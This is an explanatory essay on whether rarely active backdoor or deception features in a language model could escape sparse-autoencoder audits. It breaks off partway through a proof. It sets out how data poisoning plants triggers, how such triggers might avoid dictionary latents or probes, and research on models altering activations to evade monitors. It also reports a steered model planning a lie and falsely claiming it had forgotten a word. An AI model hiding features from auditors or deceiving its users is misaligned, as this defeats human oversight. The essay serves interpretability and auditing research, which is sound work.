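# Could a model hide rarely active dangerous features inside superposition interference?

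## Superposition, interference and feature dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings. One hoped-for use is auditing, in which researchers would look inside a language model before its release for dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing missed. The standard example is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Testers who never type the phrase see nothing wrong, but an auditor with a list of everything the model recognises might find the phrase there. How complete such a list can be depends on how networks store what they recognise and on the tools researchers have for extracting it.

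### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector. A list of 4,096 numbers amounts to an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French or that it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The usual working hypothesis gives each feature its own direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, accordingly treat an activation vector as a sum in which every active feature contributes its direction, multiplied by its strength on that token:

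$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the feature's strength, which is zero when the feature is inactive. A later layer can read feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$, which measures how far $h$ extends in that direction.

If all the directions were perpendicular, this reading would be exact. But a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and language models appear to represent many more properties than that. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. The cost is interference, the false signal that other active features add when one feature is read:

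$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The first term on the right is the true strength and the sum is the interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three arrows, each representing a feature, lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so that the dot product of any two is −½. Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation vector with its arrow. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. Networks commonly apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and here it removes both false signals, so two numbers carry three features without error. If two features are active together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which identifies the right pair but at half strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation vector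 is zero, so no method of reading it can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

Five features in a plane form a pentagon, with neighbouring arrows only 72° apart. An active feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A ReLU alone lets this positive value through, so the network has to subtract a constant before applying it. Elhage and colleagues saw small networks learn this arrangement in training. When all five features were always present, a two-dimensional network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

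Interference does harm only when features are active at the same time, and rare features seldom are. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, each active independently with probability $p$ and always at strength 1. A ReLU recovers both correctly unless both are active, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of $p$. For features active one time in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 if they share the dimension and 0.01 if only one is stored. Higher dimensions allow even more superposition, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, though results from compressed sensing show a limit on how many active features a network can recover at once.

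Interference arises when a feature is read from the activation vector. It is not a separate part of the vector, so it is imprecise to say that a feature hides in it. On every token where a rare feature is active, the vector includes the feature's full contribution, but an auditor may not know which direction to check.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Finding which few features are active in a given vector is a sparse recovery problem when the directions are already known. Finding the directions from activations alone is dictionary learning, which is much harder. An auditor who starts with only activation vectors has to solve this harder problem. The network does not, because training adjusts its earlier and later layers together, so the weights that read a feature already fit the direction in which earlier layers write it.

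The most common tool for the auditor's problem is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few directions at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder computes an activity for each entry, or latent:

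$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

where $e_i$ is a learned reading direction and $b_i$ a learned constant. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ that belong to the active latents, plus a fixed offset $c$:

$$\hat h = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The full set of directions $d_i$ is the dictionary. The difference $h - \hat h$ is the error vector, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

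$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\, \|d_i\| \,\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the average squared length of the error vector. The second penalizes latent activity, with a strength set by $\lambda$, so that the SAE learns to reconstruct each token's vector from few latents. Without this penalty, an SAE with millions of latents could rebuild any vector from many small contributions, and no single dictionary entry would need to mean anything. The factor $\|d_i\|$ is included because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving an activity and doubling the length of its direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The penalty also pulls activities below their proper values even when the direction is right, a known side effect called shrinkage. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the most active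 latents on each token.

This loss does not measure danger or a direction's effect on the model's output. A direction gets a latent if the latent reduces squared error on the training text by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. The training text for the Sonnet dictionaries resembled part of the model's original training data and included none of the human–assistant dialogues that Anthropic later trains its models on.

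Researchers choose the number of latents, or width, so it doesn't measure how many features the network has. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. They call the latents "features", as many papers do. The difference between latents and the network's features matters for an audit because one latent may blend several features, several latents may split one feature, and a feature may have no latent.

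Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. By this measure, roughly 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million alive latents. Training methods have since reduced this share. Shi and colleagues describe a recipe with an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation the other latents miss. With this recipe, 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. Without such measures, the share can reach 90% in large dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also uses the ten-million-token cutoff.

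Researchers usually report reconstruction error as a fraction of variance unexplained. In the notation above, and following the formula in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(h_k - \hat h_k)}{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(h_k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the dimensions of the layer. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the dictionary does no better than a constant guess. The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% remained unexplained. Both sums average over tokens, and a failure confined to very few tokens hardly moves either of them.

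### Why auditors want a complete list

Behavioural tests cover only a sample of a model's possible inputs, so they cannot show that it will *never* deceive its users. Elhage and colleagues proposed that if researchers could enumerate every feature in a network, they could make claims about all of its parts, including parts nobody had thought to test. They wanted to be able to claim that none of a model's deception features takes part in certain computations. They would not expect to find a model with no deception features, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a novel.

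In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) returned to the idea as a way to address worst-case behavior. Machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas safety concerns what happens on inputs unlike any seen before. Olah suggested that a complete set of features would give "a hook to enumerate over", but called this vague and highly speculative. The idea became known as enumerative safety, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes as an ambitious dream of the field. However, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the strategy relies on strong assumptions about features that are probably untrue.

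Even on its own terms, the plan requires a dictionary that includes every relevant feature, because it depends on a claim about *all* features. A dictionary that captures most of what a model represents can still be very useful for explaining or steering the model. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that Sonnet had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training the model had.

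Olah discussed the missing features in a July 2024 note, "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. A dictionary with 13 million features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the training data. Olah adds that other features may only help the model recite a single memorised passage. Such rare features might make up the vast majority of features, and those below some level of rarity might be effectively impossible to find.

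Anthropic presents the note as informal, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Its estimate counts things the model knows about, but a model can know about a café without having a direction reserved for it. The model could represent the café through a combination of more common features, such as the neighbourhood, the type of business and the words of the name, in which case the dictionary might not be missing anything. Anthropic also left open whether far more efficient methods could reach the rare features, and pointed out that these features matter less because they are uncommon. That is a fair point for explaining how a model usually works, but it doesn't reassure an auditor looking for a backdoor, because backdoors are designed to be rarely active.

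### The worry in five premises

The suspicion that a dangerous feature could escape the list combines several claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

1. A dangerous mechanism in the model depends on a feature that is almost never active on ordinary text.
2. The model can store this feature and read it reliably when it does fire, despite interference from the other active features.
3. A dictionary trained on ordinary text gives the feature no latent.
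4. The absence of the feature does not show in the reconstruction error.
5. Other kinds of audit miss it as well.

All five premises must hold for the same feature in the same model, but much of the evidence bears on only one premise at a time. A dictionary with no latents for thousands of coffee shops would support the third premise but would not bear on the first. A backdoor that works perfectly supports the second, but any decent dictionary might have a latent for its trigger. If only the fifth premise fails, the feature is missing from the list, but the auditor catches it another way.

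Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and 100 features are active on each token, all at strength 1. That count is of the same order as the number of latents active in the Sonnet dictionaries. Suppose the layer also has one dangerous feature that fires at strength 1, but only once in ten million tokens of ordinary text, so only its rarity sets it apart. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of a typical activation vector is about 100, and the dangerous feature adds about 1 when it fires.

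The dangerous feature interferes with other readings on only one token in ten million, so storing it barely harms the rest of the model. But whenever its trigger appears, the 100 ordinary features are active as usual and interfere with the reading of the dangerous feature as much as they would with any other, so its rarity doesn't make it easier to read.

Even if the dictionary contained a latent that matched the dangerous feature perfectly, the auditor could miss it because it fires so rarely. In a sample of ten million tokens it would fire once on average, and the chance that it would not fire at all is $(1 - 10^{-7})^{10^7}$, or about 37%. If it didn't fire, the auditor would classify it as dead by the usual criterion and probably never look at it.

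## Which dangerous features would be rare

Whether a dangerous feature is rarely active depends on the danger. A password that an attacker has trained a model to respond to may appear once in a billion tokens of text, or never. Deception, which many people have in mind when they talk about auditing a model, is common in fiction and the news. Triggers that depend on context, such as a date, fall between these two, as do dangerous states made up of ordinary features in an unusual combination.

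### Deception

Templeton and colleagues searched the Sonnet dictionaries for safety-related latents and listed ten under the heading of deception and social manipulation. One fires on descriptions of people fooling or tricking others, and another on people lying about what they have done. A third fires on people biding their time, most strongly on text that is largely film dialogue about revenge. Even the smallest dictionary has a latent for betrayal and double-crossing. The researchers were not surprised to find these latents, since a model's training text contains many examples of people betraying each other.

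Some of these latents also change what the model does. When the researchers held a latent for secrecy at five times its highest observed value, Sonnet used its scratchpad to plan a lie to the user. In another test, they asked Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, cannot do that on request, but Sonnet replied that it had. One latent active just before this false reply represents inner conflicts and dilemmas, which are among the most common themes in fiction. When the researchers held it at twice its highest observed value, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

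Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring too much from the list. Knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, so a latent about lying does not show that the model lies. Similarly, their latent for backdoors fires on discussions of backdoors in code and on pictures of hidden cameras, which is no evidence that Sonnet has a backdoor of its own. If Sonnet did have one, we would have no particular reason to expect this latent to fire on the trigger.

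The general concept of deception therefore does not satisfy premise 1. A narrower feature might, such as one that is active only while the model itself is misleading its overseers. Books and web pages contain few examples of this. But the model may not need a separate feature, because it could combine its representations of deception and of itself, and Sonnet has latents for both.

### Passwords and dates

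The clearest candidate for a rare feature is one that recognises a fixed password. Gaperon, a family of English–French language models, has harmless triggers that its developers planted in the training data. If an English prompt ends with *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*, the model continues in French. Hardly anyone would write this phrase by chance, so a feature that recognised the whole phrase would be inactive on almost all text that the developers had not altered.

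Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, provide figures for a much rarer trigger. They trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase by adding 250 poisoned documents to the training text. Their largest model has 13 billion parameters and saw 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained the trigger once, so the trigger's rate was

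$$\frac{250}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 10^{-9}$$

or about once in a billion tokens. An auditor who sampled ten million tokens of that same training text would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing the trigger at all.

The gibberish is less rare than the trigger. The poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text, and each had hundreds of tokens of gibberish after its trigger. A feature that stayed active while the model produced gibberish would fire hundreds of times as often as one that fired only on the trigger. It would probably also fire on the corrupted files and stray code found in any large collection of web text.

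The parts of a contextual trigger are ordinary. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) includes a backdoor that makes a model give dangerous advice when the prompt names a particular country. In the paper's example, "Country: Singapore" stands above a question about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product. Its example of a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with requests it should refuse, has "Current year: 2024" above the request. Countries and years are common in text, and the Sonnet dictionaries have latents for Rwanda, Belgium and Iceland, so a feature for the country or the year fails premise 1. The conjunction of parts may be rare, as with a medical question under a line that names Singapore.

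A feature's firing rate also depends on the text. A trigger such as a feature for the year 2031 would be rare in text that an auditor collected in 2026, but in 2031 it might be active in every conversation whose prompt includes the date. Any feature specific to conversations with an assistant could also be rare in the auditor's text and common in use, since the training text for the Sonnet dictionaries left out such conversations.

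### Common features in a rare combination

The dangerous state might be a combination of more common features, like the San Francisco cafés discussed earlier, rather than a feature of its own. If three independent features are each active on one token in a thousand, all three are active together on one token in a billion, which is as rare as the trigger in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Real features are seldom independent, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

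One way the model can respond to the combination is by adding up the effects of the three features. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when active and adds 1 to the score of a harmful reply, and the model gives this reply once the score exceeds 2.5. Any two features bring the score only to 2, so the model gives the reply only when all three are active and the score reaches 3. No direction in the activation space represents the combination, so an auditor could read every entry in a dictionary of all the model's features and still see nothing alarming.

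Alternatively, a neuron in a later layer could compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 + f_3 - 2)$$

which is 1 when all three features are active and 0 otherwise. The neuron's output is a new feature, and a very rare one. In this case premise 1 fails in the earlier layer and holds in the later one, so an auditor with a dictionary for only one layer could miss it for that reason alone. There is probably a limit to how many such combinations a network can compute. Shi and colleagues review a result that, for certain families of simple logical tasks, a network of fixed depth able to compute every task needs more width than a layer that merely stores the answers.

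### Three senses of "hide"

A feature may be hidden because a dictionary omits it by accident, because an attacker planted it where auditors are unlikely to look, or because the model itself conceals it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Dictionaries do omit some features by accident. Sonnet could name every London borough, but its largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. A dangerous feature that was equally rare would be no more likely to get a latent.

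There is also good evidence that attackers can plant backdoors. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned behaved normally without the trigger, and those that Mahmoud and colleagues studied were built to do the same. That is enough to pass behavioural tests, but an attacker who also wanted to evade a dictionary would have to choose a trigger, or a way of training it in, that leaves the dictionary with no latent for it. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their defences still need testing against attackers who adapt to them, and acknowledge that their findings could help an attacker avoid the features that defenders monitor.

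There is much less evidence that a model would hide dangerous features itself. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness et al., 2025), which studies language models that learn to alter their activations so that monitors miss them. This suggests that models can acquire the ability, but it doesn't show that they would do so without training aimed at that result, or that they would evade monitors by making features fire rarely. A model can evade a monitor by moving its activations away from the direction the monitor measures, however often the feature fires.

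None of the five premises requires intent, but intent makes a feature that is both dangerous and extremely rare more likely. Without intent, both properties have to arise by accident, whereas an attacker can make the feature rare by choosing a phrase that nobody uses.

### How a model learns something so rare

A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens seems hardly worth learning. The toy models of superposition make this more precise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a version in which each feature has an importance $s_i$, the weight that training gives to errors on that feature. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, always at strength 1, then leaving it out costs the model about

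$$s_i\, p_i$$

in expected error. A feature active on one token in a hundred costs ten million times as much to omit as an equally important one active on one token in a billion. On the other hand, rare features are also cheap to store, and *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that several of them can occupy neighbouring directions.

Whether a network stores a rare feature depends on how much room it has. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature the same importance but its own firing probability. Depending on the data and the width of the layer, the network that minimises the loss may store every feature or only some, as in the five-feature example of Elhage and colleagues. The vectors of the omitted features shrink to almost zero length. On this account, a network without room for every feature should drop a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens before most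 other features, unless the trigger is extremely important.

The experiments of Souly and colleagues do not fully fit this account. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. Attacks with 100 documents failed. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the poisoned share of the training text was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

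Larger models also have more capacity, which might have offset their lower share of poisoned text. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This changed the poisoned share fourfold without changing the model's size, and the attack worked about equally well. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often a backdoor worked, while the number of poisoned examples mattered far more.

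By the formula above, a trigger that is 20 times rarer should be 20 times less worth storing. A plausible explanation for the mismatch is that the toy-model account describes the network that minimises average loss, whereas real training is a finite series of small corrections. Each poisoned document pushes the model towards the backdoor, and clean documents do little to push it back because they never contain the trigger. But they do have some effect. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the output from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

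An attack on Apertus, another family of language models, nearly failed, which fits the idea that poisoning needs a minimum number of examples. The Apertus training text includes 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to make the models answer in German after a trigger. In early tests, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, could not trigger the released models reliably, and they suggest that there were too few examples. The models had about 100 exposures to the poisoned conversations, the same number that failed for Souly and colleagues, but this may be a coincidence because the two attacks differ in both the behaviour and the training.

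A model can learn to respond to something it has seen a few hundred times in hundreds of billions of tokens. Training does not treat malicious documents differently from others, so a few hundred consistent documents that reached the web by accident could presumably have a similar effect. However, the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested produced simple behaviours, such as gibberish and language switching. They leave open how many examples a more complex behaviour would need, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that companies do before release.

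### How a model stores a planted trigger

Much of the machinery behind a backdoor may be active often, even if the trigger is rare. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined the Gaperon models at three sizes to find which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) matter most to the triggers. For each head, they took its average output on prompts with the real trigger and inserted it into a run with a fake one. They then measured how much more likely this made the French or German continuation. They used a similar procedure without triggers to identify the heads that ordinarily convey a text's language.

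For each model and language, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for the language. Between three and six heads appeared in both lists, far more than expected by chance. They conclude that the triggers rely on existing language components rather than a separate mechanism. That fairly describes the overall pattern, but in every comparison at least four of the trigger's ten heads were not among the top language heads. Sharing a head also doesn't mean sharing a feature, because one head can write many different directions.

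Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. In layers 3 to 7, about ten heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token's position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six orders of its three words, and about 70% of the time when the words were fully reversed. Scrambling the tokens across the words nearly destroyed the effect. The model thus seems to recognise each word and then add up the results, much like the neuron described above that responds to three features at once.

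The signal then stays at that position through the middle of the network. Kulumba and colleagues almost eliminated the French output by replacing the activation vector there, at any single layer, with one from a run without a working trigger. In the last layer, a block of neurons uses the signal to make French words more likely, which accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read activation vectors, to distinguish French from English. On ordinary French text the probes were right at every layer. On triggered prompts they classified the text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, although the signal that would soon produce French was present throughout. The researchers propose that this signal travels in directions perpendicular to the one that normally marks French. Their measurements give this only limited support, because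 they could not find a stable direction for French in most of these layers. For auditing, the firmer finding is that a probe for the outcome of a backdoor can miss the signal that causes it. A dictionary might still capture that signal, and Antoun and colleagues did find latents for the Gaperon triggers.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that quite different backdoors share some parts. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and used an SAE to see which latents changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five latents were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. The researchers then tested these five on backdoors they had not used to find them. Suppressing one latent reduced success by 96% for a backdoor that falsified sentiment ratings and by 79% for the country backdoor. Strengthening another produced the false ratings on 89% of prompts without a trigger.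 But for a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing the model's weights directly, no single latent reduced success by more than 42%.

Mahmoud and colleagues used existing public SAEs for each model family rather than training new ones to find backdoors, so the five latents most likely represent something that occurs in ordinary text and that the backdoors use. The researchers suggest that the latents help switch the model from one mode of behaviour to another, though their exact role remains unclear.

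In a backdoor with a fixed password, the rare part is most likely the recognition of the complete trigger and the signal that carries this recognition to later layers. The trigger's individual words or tokens can be much more common, and the response often relies on abilities the model uses all the time, such as writing French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components. Backdoor triggers can also be much rarer than Gaperon's. Antoun and colleagues report that triggered examples make up about 0.02% of the Gaperon training mixture, which is over a hundred times the poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. A model trained on only 250 triggered examples might store the trigger differently.

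## Reading a rare feature through interference

Premise 2 requires that the model can read the dangerous feature reliably when it fires. Planted backdoors show that models can respond reliably to a rare trigger, but not how strong the signal behind the response is. Its strength also matters to an auditor, because a signal that stands out from the interference for the model may also stand out for an SAE. Much depends on whether the model reads the feature in one linear step or in several.

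### The noise in a linear reading

Suppose the dangerous feature has direction $w$ and strength $f$. As before, a later layer that takes the dot product $w \cdot h$ gets $f$ plus the interference $\sum_j (w \cdot w_j)\, f_j$ from the other active features. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions and $k$ the number of other active features. If all the directions are random vectors of length 1, each dot product $w \cdot w_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. Its average square is $1/d$, because the squares of a unit vector's components along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1 and no axis is special. The variances of independent terms add, so if the $k$ features all have strength 1, the interference has a standard deviation of

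$$\sigma = \sqrt{k/d}$$

In the running example, with 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, this is 10/64, or about 0.156. The interference is a sum of many small terms, so it roughly follows a normal distribution.

The same text always produces the same activation vector, so the interference is not random for any particular text. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) explains that it still behaves like noise because a reader that takes a single dot product lacks the information to separate the feature's contribution from the other features' contributions. A more capable reader might have that information, and the main objection discussed below is based on this possibility.

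### What rarity costs

To act on the reading, the model needs a threshold $t$, which a single neuron can apply by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h - t)$. Suppose false alarms should be no more common than true firings. For a feature that fires once in ten million tokens, interference alone may then exceed $t$ on at most one token in ten million. A normal distribution exceeds its mean by 5.2 standard deviations about that often, so the threshold has to be about

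$$5.2 \times 0.156 \approx 0.81$$

When the feature fires at strength 1, the reading averages 1, but interference drags it below 0.81 about 12% of the time. The feature needs a strength of about 1.18 for the model to catch 99% of its firings. The same calculation for other firing rates gives:

| Firing rate | Threshold in standard deviations | Threshold | Strength needed to catch 99% of firings |
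|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.2 | 0.81 | 1.18 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.0 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

A rarer feature must therefore be stronger when it fires, but not by much. Between the first row and the last, the feature becomes ten million times rarer while the required strength less than doubles. The tail of a normal distribution falls off so quickly that the threshold grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$, where $p$ is the firing rate. Cowsik and colleagues derive the same growth for small networks that compress and rebuild sparse data, where the threshold takes the form of a negative constant added before the ReLU. However, all the features in their networks are equally rare, so making them rarer also reduces the interference, because fewer are active at once. Making a single feature rarer while the others stay common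 does not reduce the interference from those others.

If the model reads the feature in this way, the feature must be about as strong as an ordinary feature whenever it fires. An ordinary SAE encoder reads features in the same way, so a latent with the right reading direction would separate the feature from the interference as well as the model does. The model's only advantage would be that it already has the direction.

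### How far the assumptions hold

The calculation assumes that every active feature has strength 1. More generally, the variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths divided by $d$, which is roughly the squared length of the activation vector divided by $d$. How well a feature can be read therefore depends on its strength relative to the length of the whole vector. In the running example the vector has a length of about 10, so a strength of 0.81 is about 8% of that length. Many models rescale activation vectors to a standard length before a layer reads them, but Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that this changes the signal and the interference by the same factor.

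Feature strengths in real models are far from equal. In one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, Vompa found a few extremely strong activations, with strength falling steeply after them. A few strong features can dominate the interference, so it may not follow a normal distribution. Strong features that are active on nearly every token cause fewer errors than their size suggests, because they shift every reading by about the same amount, and raising or lowering the threshold can correct for this.

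The assumption of random directions seems roughly right on average, though slightly optimistic. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured 40 published sets of directions, 24 from SAE decoders and 16 from layers of a language model. For each set, they compared the average squared interference under the best possible linear reading with the minimum for any set of the same size. Random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum, while the published sets exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%. A 20% increase in squared interference would raise the threshold in the running example from 0.81 to about 0.89.

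The excess seems to come from what the models learned. In SAEs trained by the same recipe on a model with random weights, Borobia and colleagues found an excess of less than 1% in all ten layers they compared. But these figures are averages over the directions in a dictionary, and a few badly placed directions account for much of the excess. The averages don't show how much interference a particular feature of the network receives, especially one that the dictionary lacks.

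Training can also place a feature better than chance would. The model can read a feature along a different direction from the one used to store it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an example with one feature for cats and another for happiness, stored in overlapping directions. If the reading direction for cats is perpendicular to the stored direction for happiness, and vice versa, the model reads both without error. With many more features than dimensions, a reading direction cannot avoid all the other features, but it can avoid the strongest or most often active ones. A dangerous feature read in this way could be weaker than the table suggests.

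However, interference from related features may be worse than random interference. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as Christmas and December, can have similar directions. This helps the model when both are present, but makes unusual combinations such as Christmas in July harder to read. If a network stored the feature for a complete trigger phrase close to the features for its words, text containing only some of those words would produce a large false reading. If the words are rare, such near misses are also rare in ordinary text, so they might barely hurt the model's performance.

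The calculation also uses a normal approximation more than five standard deviations from the mean, where it can easily fail. Vompa tested a similar approximation on random directions, with 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. In the largest simulations, with 4,096 features, the trials could measure the chance of misreading at least one feature down to 0.25%, or less than one in a million per feature. This is nearly as far into the tail as the example goes. The approximation became more accurate as failures became rarer. The simulated features were random, so these results support the arithmetic but not its application to a trained model.

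Finally, the calculation assumes a single reading at a single place. If the model averages four readings with independent interference, the standard deviation halves and the threshold falls from 0.81 to 0.41. The Gaperon models might benefit from similar averaging, since about ten attention heads contribute to their trigger signal. However, readings in successive layers share much of the same interference, because each layer adds to the activation vector without replacing it. A model can also tolerate more false alarms if a single one has no consequences, for example if the harmful behaviour starts only after several consecutive tokens exceed the threshold.

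All of these adjustments still require an active feature to have some minimum strength. Borobia and colleagues show why this requirement is unavoidable when the reader applies a fixed threshold to a linear reading. If an active feature can be arbitrarily weak, its activation vectors come arbitrarily close to those in which it is inactive, so no threshold separates the two cases.

### How many dimensions a reliable reading needs

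Mathematicians have studied a harder version of the problem, in which a reader must recover *all* of a layer's features, not just one. If the layer has $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once, the number of dimensions required depends on what the reader may compute and which combinations of features it must handle.

The classical results come from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Here the reader may use any method, as long as it knows the directions. One such method, basis pursuit, considers every list of strengths that would produce the observed activation vector and picks the one with the smallest total:

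$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f'} \sum_i |f'_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad W f' = h$$

where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. As Garg and colleagues recount, there are sets of directions for which this recovers every combination of up to $k$ active features exactly, with only

$$d = O\!\left(k \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions. The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of". For $k = 100$ and a million features, the expression inside the brackets is about 900, well below the 4,096 dimensions of the running example, though the constant also matters.

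The guarantee depends on a condition called restricted isometry. It requires $W$ to roughly preserve the length of every list of strengths $f$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries:

$$(1-\delta)\,\|f\|^2 \;\le\; \|Wf\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|f\|^2$$

Vompa cites a result that any $\delta$ below $\sqrt{2} - 1$ (about 0.41) is enough. The condition involves $2k$ features because the difference between two combinations of $k$ features can have up to $2k$ non-zero entries. If $W$ sent such a difference to zero, both combinations would produce the same activation vector and nothing could distinguish them. The three arrows at 120° described earlier fail this way. Suitable random directions satisfy the condition with high probability, but Shi and colleagues stress that someone would have to check whether a trained network does.

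Garg and colleagues ask what happens if the reader may only take one dot product per feature. They require every reading to be within $\epsilon$ of the true strength, for every combination of up to $k$ features with strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that

$$d = O_\epsilon(k^2 \log m)$$

dimensions are enough and that

$$d = \Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

are necessary, where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of" and the subscript means that the constant depends on $\epsilon$. The necessary number of dimensions thus grows almost with the square of the number of active features, whereas basis pursuit needs only a number roughly proportional to $k$. Both allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

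The number of dimensions is sufficient if it keeps every overlap between two directions below $\epsilon/k$, because $k$ active features then cannot add more than $\epsilon$ to any reading. Random directions have overlaps this small if there are enough dimensions. For $k = 100$, $\epsilon = \tfrac12$ and a million features, Garg and colleagues' construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions, over 500 times as many as the running example has.

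The proof that nearly $k^2$ dimensions are necessary runs as follows:

1. Put all the overlaps between reading directions and stored directions into an $m \times m$ table. The entries on the diagonal, where each feature meets its own reading direction, must be close to 1. The table has rank at most $d$, because all the directions lie in a space of $d$ dimensions.
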